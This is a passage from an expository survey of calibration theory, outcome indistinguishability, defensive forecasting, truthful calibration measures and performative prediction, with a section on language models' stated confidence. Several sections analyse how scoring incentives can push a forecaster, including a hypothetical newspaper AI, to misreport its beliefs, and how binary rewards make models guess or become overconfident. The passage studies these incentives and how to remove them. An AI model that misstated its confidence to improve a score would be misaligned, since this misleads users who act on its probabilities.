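Computer scientists approached the problem with a standard from cryptography, where a string of digits counts as random enough if no efficient program can tell it from a truly random one. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies this standard to predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can observe that chance, because each patient either survives or dies. But we can test whether the real outcomes look like outcomes drawn at random from the predictor's probabilities.

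Nature here is a fixed population of cases with their outcomes. For a random case i, let o be the real outcome, and let õ be a simulated outcome that equals 1 with the predicted probability p(i). A distinguisher A is a program that looks at a case and an outcome and answers 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if every A in the class satisfies

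|Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

The "p" after the semicolon stands for whatever access the distinguisher has to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues describe four levels, using the example of a medical board that audits a survival predictor:

| Level | What the board sees besides patients and outcomes |
|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The prediction for each sampled patient |
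| Oracle access | Predictions for any patients it asks about, real or invented |
| Code access | The program itself |

Unlike the tests in Sandroni's theorem, a distinguisher has no answer that counts as passing. For example, it might answer 1 more often when two groups have similar survival rates. If the real rates differ widely, a predictor that makes the groups look alike produces more 1s than the real outcomes do, and that difference distinguishes its predictions from reality.

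Sample access is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. Suppose a predictor gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease and 200 of them develop it, so the forecasts are calibrated overall. But of the 100 patients with a certain medical history, 56 fall ill, compared with 144 of the other 900. A distinguisher that answers 1 whenever a patient has this history and falls ill will do so for 5.6% of the real cases and 2% of the simulated ones. The predictor fails this test if ε is smaller than the difference of 3.6 percentage points. Conversely, any distinguisher defines groups of patients for whom it would answer 1 after a given outcome. If the predictor is calibrated within those groups, the distinguisher can barely tell real cases from simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues compare these groups to the sets of days that checking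 rules select.

An algorithm can build such a predictor from any initial forecasts. It repeatedly searches the class for a distinguisher with an advantage above ε and adjusts the forecasts to reduce that advantage, which in the example means raising the predicted risk for patients with the medical history. Let D(i) be the distinguisher's answer for case i with outcome 1 minus its answer with outcome 0. If p*(i) is the true probability, the advantage is the absolute value of the average of (p*(i) − p(i)) · D(i). Adding ε · D(i) to each forecast, or subtracting it if the average is negative, reduces the mean squared distance to the true probabilities by at least ε². That distance is at most 1 at the start, so the process ends after at most 1/ε² corrections, or 400 if ε is 0.05. The auditor can estimate the advantage from real outcomes without knowing p*.

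If the distinguishers have either no access or sample access to the predictor, it is only moderately larger than they are, however complicated Nature is. With oracle access, each correction may call the previous predictor many times, so the size can grow exponentially in 1/ε². The bound for code access is doubly exponential.

Dwork and colleagues give evidence that much of this computation is unavoidable with oracle access. Their example involves counting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Outcomes in one part of the population encode information about the number of three-point cliques in a network, those in the next part about four-point cliques, and so on. A distinguisher can count four-point cliques by querying the predictor for one three-point count per point in the network. Every distinguisher is therefore fast, but a predictor that satisfies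 all of them has to count the largest cliques, which researchers believe becomes rapidly harder with clique size. As in the factoring test, checking predictions is easier than making them. Dwork and colleagues infer that auditors of risk predictors, including those that courts use, should be able to query the algorithm rather than just see its past predictions.

### From a population to an adversarial sequence

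In a fixed population, we assume that past cases are representative of future ones. Calibration alone is then trivial, because one can forecast the average outcome for everybody, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. When Nature is adversarial, there is no population to learn from, so any guarantee can only concern the record so far. A method called defensive forecasting connects the two settings.

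In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had Sceptic announce before each forecast how much it would bet at every possible forecast value. If the bet at forecast c is S(c) and the outcome is a, Sceptic gains S(c) · (a − c). If S is continuous, the zero-crossing step from continuous calibration gives Forecaster a value at which Sceptic cannot gain, so Forecaster does not need to randomize. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives the randomized version from this one by smoothing discontinuous bets into continuous ones.

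Vovk and colleagues tried one such method on 1,000 simulated coin tosses followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the tosses, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the frequency so far. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but slowed around 50%, where they had been during the coin tosses.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, turn the method into a general recipe. The forecaster lists features of the case and the forecast, such as a patient's age or closeness to 70%, and chooses each forecast so that the new error, weighted by these features, cannot reinforce the accumulated ones. After T periods the average weighted error is at most a constant divided by √T. The link to outcome indistinguishability is a short identity. For any function f of the case, forecast and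 outcome, its value on the real outcome a minus its expected value on a simulated one is

(a − p) · (f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0))

where x is the case and p the forecast. If the second factor is a weighted sum of the listed features, the average difference also shrinks like 1/√T. The outcomes then look as if they came from the forecasts, even if Nature saw each forecast before choosing.

The result depends heavily on the features. If the only requirement is that the average forecast match the overall frequency, the recipe just repeats the last outcome. For a basketball player's free throws, it forecasts a 100% chance of a hit after every hit and 0% after every miss. Over T throws, its average forecast is within 1/T of the player's success rate, although the individual forecasts may be terrible.

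The recipe also works for a fixed population. The forecaster runs it through a random sample of n cases, saves the forecasting rule used at each step, and picks one of these n rules at random for each new case. Perdomo and Recht show that the expected weighted error on new cases is no larger than the average error guaranteed on the sample. Here the guarantee extends to future cases because they come from the same population as the sample.

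Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend the method from yes-or-no events to generative models, which give a probability distribution over many possible outcomes, such as the next word in a text. For each test in a chosen class, which may be infinite, they compare its total value on the real outcomes with its total expected value on the model's simulated outcomes. After T periods the two totals differ by at most a constant times √T, even if an adversary picks the data. Even if the outcomes really came from the model, chance alone would produce a difference of that order. The running time per period grows logarithmically with the number of periods so far.

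For text, the class could contain all linear functions of a fixed language model's numerical representation of the preceding words. If the representation and the test's weights each have length at most 1, the average difference after a million words is at most 0.004. Farina and Perdomo also consider daily rainfall in the 50 US states. Their model matches the average rainfall in each state and the correlations between states, when tested with linear functions of the weather data. Yet each day's forecast consists of only 51 possible rainfall maps, each with a probability. A test outside the class could immediately show that the forecast is wrong by checking whether the actual rainfall matched any of those maps.

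### Irrefutable forecasts with and without understanding

Dwork and colleagues see both good and bad news in such results. A predictor can pass every efficient test in a large class, so it can stand in for the true probabilities wherever those tests cover what the user cares about. But it can still be far from the truth. Suppose half of a population is certain to fall ill, the other half is certain not to, and no efficient program can tell the halves apart. Then no efficient test can refute a forecast of 50% for everyone, although it is wrong by 50 percentage points in every case. A new measurement, such as a blood test, might separate the halves and refute the forecast.

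Recht is more sceptical in the blog post *Calibrated Games* (2026). If the evaluation metrics are fixed in advance, a defensive forecaster can do well on weather, sports or elections without knowing anything about them, so Recht warns that scoring well on those metrics isn't the same as being able to foresee outcomes.

The sceptical reading is strongest where the tests are weak, as with the free throws. Richer tests rule out more uninformative forecasts. On the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, a forecaster that satisfies the rule about two 0s has to predict the 1 that follows, whether or not we would say it understands the pattern. Gopalan and Hu report a more general result, that multicalibration over a rich class of groups guarantees low prediction losses, which calibration alone does not. Much of the knowledge is then in the choice of groups and features. Even so, as Perdomo and Recht stress, no statistic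 of past outcomes can establish that the process behind them will stay the same.

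## What calibrated probabilities tell the user of an AI system, and whether they are honest

Most users cannot judge how an AI system arrives at its probabilities, but they can ask how well they would do by acting on them. Calibration is most clearly useful for answering that question.

### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Gopalan and Hu assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to having none on a rainy day. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 · (1 − p) with an umbrella and 0.9 · p without one. The two are equal at p = 10%, so the user should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is higher than that.

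Suppose it rains on 30 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast. The user carries an umbrella on all of them and loses a total of 7, but would have lost 27 by leaving it at home. Now suppose it rains on 20 of the 100 days with a 5% forecast. The user leaves the umbrella at home and loses 18, but would have lost only 8 by carrying it. The user's regret is the average loss that they could have avoided, in hindsight, by responding differently to each forecast value. On the days with a 5% forecast, it is 10 over 100 days, or 0.1 per day. Calibrated forecasts leave no regret, because the best response to a 30% chance of rain is also the best response to a group of days of which 30% are rainy.

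In the 2026 version of *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove this for every bounded payoff at once. They turn each user's payoffs into a scoring rule that penalizes a forecast by the user's loss from the action it recommends. This rule is proper because the action recommended by the true probability has the lowest expected loss. Under this rule, the calibration error at a forecast value p is the user's extra loss from acting on p instead of the observed frequency q(p). The average of this extra loss over all forecasts is the user's regret. When payoffs are bounded, the extra loss at p is at most a constant times |q(p) − p|, so the regret vanishes whenever the calibration score does. Conversely, if no user with bounded payoffs has any regret, the forecasts are calibrated.

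Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit Foster and Vohra with an early form of this link, from 1999. They also show how the loss from miscalibration depends on the calibration score, K. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no user loses more than 2K per decision on average, and for some decision the loss is at least K². A particular user may lose nothing. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast, so that K is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or above would do the same with corrected forecasts, but someone with a cutoff of 30% would take one on the 40% days and leave it at home if the forecast were corrected to 20%.

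A good Brier score does not protect every user in this way, as Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration*. Suppose it rains on 12% of winter days and 28% of summer days, the two seasons are equally long, and a forecaster says 9% in winter and 28% in summer. These forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.154, which is better than the 0.16 for always forecasting the average of 20%. But Gopalan and Hu's umbrella user, with a cutoff of 10%, has an average loss of 0.09 per day with these forecasts and 0.08 with the constant one.

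### When the forecasts carry little information

"No regret" compares the user only with others who see the same forecasts. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) took a forecast-hedging algorithm that Foster published in 1999 and ran it on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012. Its options were 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. After about 2,000 forecasts it predicted 35% every time, close to the share of recorded hours with rain, which was about 37%.

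The algorithm got stuck because it may repeat a forecast value as long as the observed frequency for that value stays inside a ten-point interval. Once the frequency of rain after a 35% forecast had settled between 30% and 40%, the algorithm did not have to change its forecast. The umbrella user would carry an umbrella every hour, at an average loss of about 0.063, and would have no regret. Perfect forecasts could have reduced the loss to zero.

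An expert who adopted such an algorithm would become calibrated by ignoring what it knows about the weather. Foster and Hart's calibeating avoids this. Its simplest version replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert gave the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the expert said 70%, the expert's next 70% forecast becomes 40%. The expert's forecasts still determine how the days are grouped, and the procedure changes only the probability assigned to each group. In the long run this lowers the expert's Brier score by at least its squared calibration score, even if an adversary picks both the weather and the expert's forecasts.

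The corrected forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a randomized version that is calibrated as well. Users with sharp cutoffs may not benefit from a better Brier score, because Foster and Hart found that it can come with a worse result under another proper scoring rule. A randomized procedure that groups days by both the expert's forecast and its own avoids this problem. Up to a small error, it raises every user's average payoff by at least the regret that the expert's original forecasts would have caused.

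Gupta and Ramdas applied calibeating to machine-learning classifiers on four datasets, including one of about 12,000 bank customers whom they sorted roughly by age so that later cases differed from earlier ones. They first adjusted the classifier's probabilities with a two-parameter curve, which they updated after each outcome, and then replaced each adjusted forecast with the frequency of the event in past cases from the same bin. This combination had the lowest calibration error on all four datasets, and the refinement score generally worsened by only about 0.005. With ten bins, a variant that hedges within each bin is guaranteed an expected calibration error of at most 0.07 after a million forecasts, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

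### Calibrated, informative and sincere

A probability report can be calibrated, informative or sincere, and it is sincere if it matches what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who knows that rainy and dry days alternate but always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, but neither informative nor sincere. A sincere forecaster with a false theory of the weather may be badly calibrated.

Rewarding a forecaster for calibration can even encourage it to lie. Suppose it has rained on 7 of the 10 days with a 50% forecast, so the gap between actual and predicted rainy days is 7 − 5 = 2. The forecaster is now certain that tomorrow will be dry. If it truthfully says 0%, the gap at 50% stays at 2 and the new forecast adds no error. If it says 50%, the forecasts imply 5.5 rainy days out of 11, and the gap falls to 1.5. Under the Brier score, the 50% forecast would add a penalty of 0.25 for that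 day, while the 0% forecast would add none.

Such lies can eliminate the calibration error, as in Qiao and Valiant's example of a forecaster who keeps saying 50% after the coin tosses have ended. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which each toss is followed by a 0 and a 1 that the forecaster knows are coming. The forecaster can then offset each toss right away by saying 50% again before whichever of the two is the opposite of the toss.

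The problem also arises with ordinary sequences such as coin tosses, where forecasters can greatly reduce their smooth calibration error by moving their forecasts away from the probabilities they believe. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that untruthful forecasts have the same advantage whenever outcomes are independent and no probability is close to 0 or 1.

### Measures that reward the truth

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster that knows the true probabilities minimizes its expected penalty by reporting them. Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that is always zero is truthful. Two further requirements are completeness, meaning that the penalty tends to zero for correct probabilities, and soundness, meaning that the penalty does not tend to zero for systematically wrong ones. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because correct forecasts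 of a fair coin always score 0.25.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a measure in which a coin toss decides whether each period counts, and the penalty is the expected smooth calibration error over the periods that do. A forecaster can no longer tell exactly which past errors it needs to offset, so it gains little by lying. A truthful forecaster's expected penalty is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

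*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a measure that is exactly truthful for forecasters that submit all their predictions before seeing any outcomes. For each possible cutoff, the measure divides the predictions into those below it and those above it, squares the total error in each group, adds the two squares, and divides by the square of the number of predictions. It then averages the results over all cutoffs.

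The choice of weights matters here. The squared calibration score divides each group's squared error by the size of the group. If all the true probabilities are near 50%, chance alone then contributes about 1/(4T) for every forecast value in use, so a forecaster can reduce its penalty by using fewer values. In the extreme case it announces one average for everybody. Hartline and colleagues leave out the division by group size. Chance then adds the same amount however the forecaster groups the cases:

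expected penalty = penalty measured against the true probabilities + (1/T²) · Σ p(1 − p)

In this sum, p is the true probability of each case. The first term is zero if the forecaster reports p, and the forecaster cannot change the last term.

Forecasters that see outcomes as they go can still respond to past errors. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful for them. In their simplest example, n fair coin tosses precede n outcomes that are certain to be 1. With probability 2^(−n), all the tosses come up 0. A truthful record then has n forecasts of 50% followed only by 0s, and n forecasts of 100% followed by 1s. A forecaster that instead keeps saying 50% ends up with 2n such forecasts, half of them followed by a 1. A complete and sound measure has to prefer this second record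 if n is large enough. (This version assumes that the measure ignores the order of events, and the full proof removes that assumption.)

For 20 tosses, the temptation to misreport arises in about one in a million sequences. Gokul and colleagues show that a measure can make this kind of incentive extremely small. They subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error, treat any negative result as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's error almost always falls within the allowance, leaving no calibration penalty to reduce, and the Brier term penalizes false reports. The ratio of the truthful forecaster's expected penalty to the minimum approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as T grows.

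Measures based on users' payoffs have a similar conflict. Gokul and colleagues cite a proof in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) that a measure cannot be exactly truthful and also provide guarantees for decision-makers.

### The stated confidence of language models

Language models can state a confidence in words or numbers alongside an answer. Developers often train them on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting ignorance. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which concerns models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of options, predicts that such a reward will also make those models overconfident. If option A is right 60% of the time and the model picks options at random according to its own probabilities, its average reward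 is highest when it gives A a probability of 100%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward instead. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the model earns 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the squared difference between this number and its confidence. If the answer has a probability b of being right and the model states c, the expected reward is

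b − [b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c²] = b² − (c − b)²

The expected reward is highest at c = b, where it equals b², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone wouldn't ensure this, since a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get a perfect score.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that the method's developers proved both properties for a certain class of proper scoring rules, but the properties do not hold for all such rules. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence has a higher reward, 0.

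*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a Brier reward, but applies it to the confidence that the model states about its reasoning as well as its final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open-source scheme in which the model picks an option at random from its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave to that option. At 60%, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6, so the average reward is zero if the option is right 60% of the time. On average, the resulting updates follow the slope of the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* itself trains on synthetic questions with known answers, so it can apply a scoring rule directly and avoid the noise from random picks.

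With these rewards, a model does best on the training questions by reporting its actual confidence. Neither the rewards nor a good calibration score on a fixed test set guarantees that it will do so on other questions. Foster and Vohra's theorem concerns a forecaster that learns each outcome and can use it to adjust the next forecast, so it doesn't cover a language model whose weights no longer change and which never learns whether its answers were right. Such a model's test score is ordinary statistical evidence about its calibration on questions similar to those in the test.

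In a simulation by Gupta and Ramdas, a model stopped being calibrated as its inputs drifted. The chance of a positive outcome switched between 10% and 90% each time the input crossed a multiple of 5. They trained the model on the first 1,000 cases, in which most inputs were between −5 and 10, and then let the inputs drift upward to around 24 over the next 5,000. The model was still well calibrated on cases 1,501 to 2,000. On the last 500 it predicted roughly the opposite of the truth, although the rule connecting inputs to outcomes had not changed. The two-parameter correction, which used each new outcome, came to reverse the model's predictions.

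A reasoner may need a probability even for a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7, if it doesn't have time to compute the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. It treats each probability as the price of a bet, and prevents any trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible losses from making unlimited profits. Among other properties, Garrabrant and colleagues want such a reasoner to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the statements it gives a 30% chance are true. For the digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each possible value about 10% if it finds no efficient way to predict them. The guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues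 call the algorithm impractical.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. AI forecasts of share prices or elections could easily affect the outcomes.

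*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest forecast as one that equals what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the chance p of a bank run, and the actual chance is then 20% plus half of p, because worried readers withdraw their money. The only honest forecast is 40%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the AI publishes 0%, it believes the chance is 20%, but its expected penalty is only 0.20, the lowest that any forecast achieves. The penalty is lower because publishing 0% makes the outcome easier to predict.

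Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts when a forecast can influence the outcome. When they draw that influence at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no events, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. This is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

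When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be honest. In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because publishing any of them makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The expected Brier score is the same for 10% and 90%, although a run is nine times as likely at 90%.

The incentive to manipulate depends on how the developer trains the system. In the first bank example, suppose the developer repeatedly refits the forecast to the frequency observed after the previous forecast. Starting from 0%, the forecasts move to 20%, 30%, 35% and onward toward the honest 40%. Each refit takes the observed frequency as fixed, so training doesn't reward the system for influencing it. Oesterheld and colleagues find that this kind of refitting, several other learning methods and prediction markets lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts.

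*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always find calibrated forecasts of this kind efficiently, even without knowing how forecasts affect outcomes. The proof uses algorithms from a line of research that Perdomo credits Foster and Vohra with pioneering. The forecasts can also be multicalibrated, in which case the outcomes look as if the forecasts had not influenced them.

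Calibrated probabilities may be honest and still be useless. Suppose that announcing a probability makes the event happen with exactly that probability. A constant forecast of 50% is then honest and perfectly calibrated, but it makes every outcome as unpredictable as a coin toss, while a forecast of 100% would be equally honest and always right. Perdomo proves that forecasts can be calibrated with respect to every bounded test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

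Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a bank run if the central bank intervenes and the chance if it does not. A forecaster could still misstate these to steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what another loses, and shows that this can reward honest conditional forecasts. So far, the experimental support comes from a toy environment.
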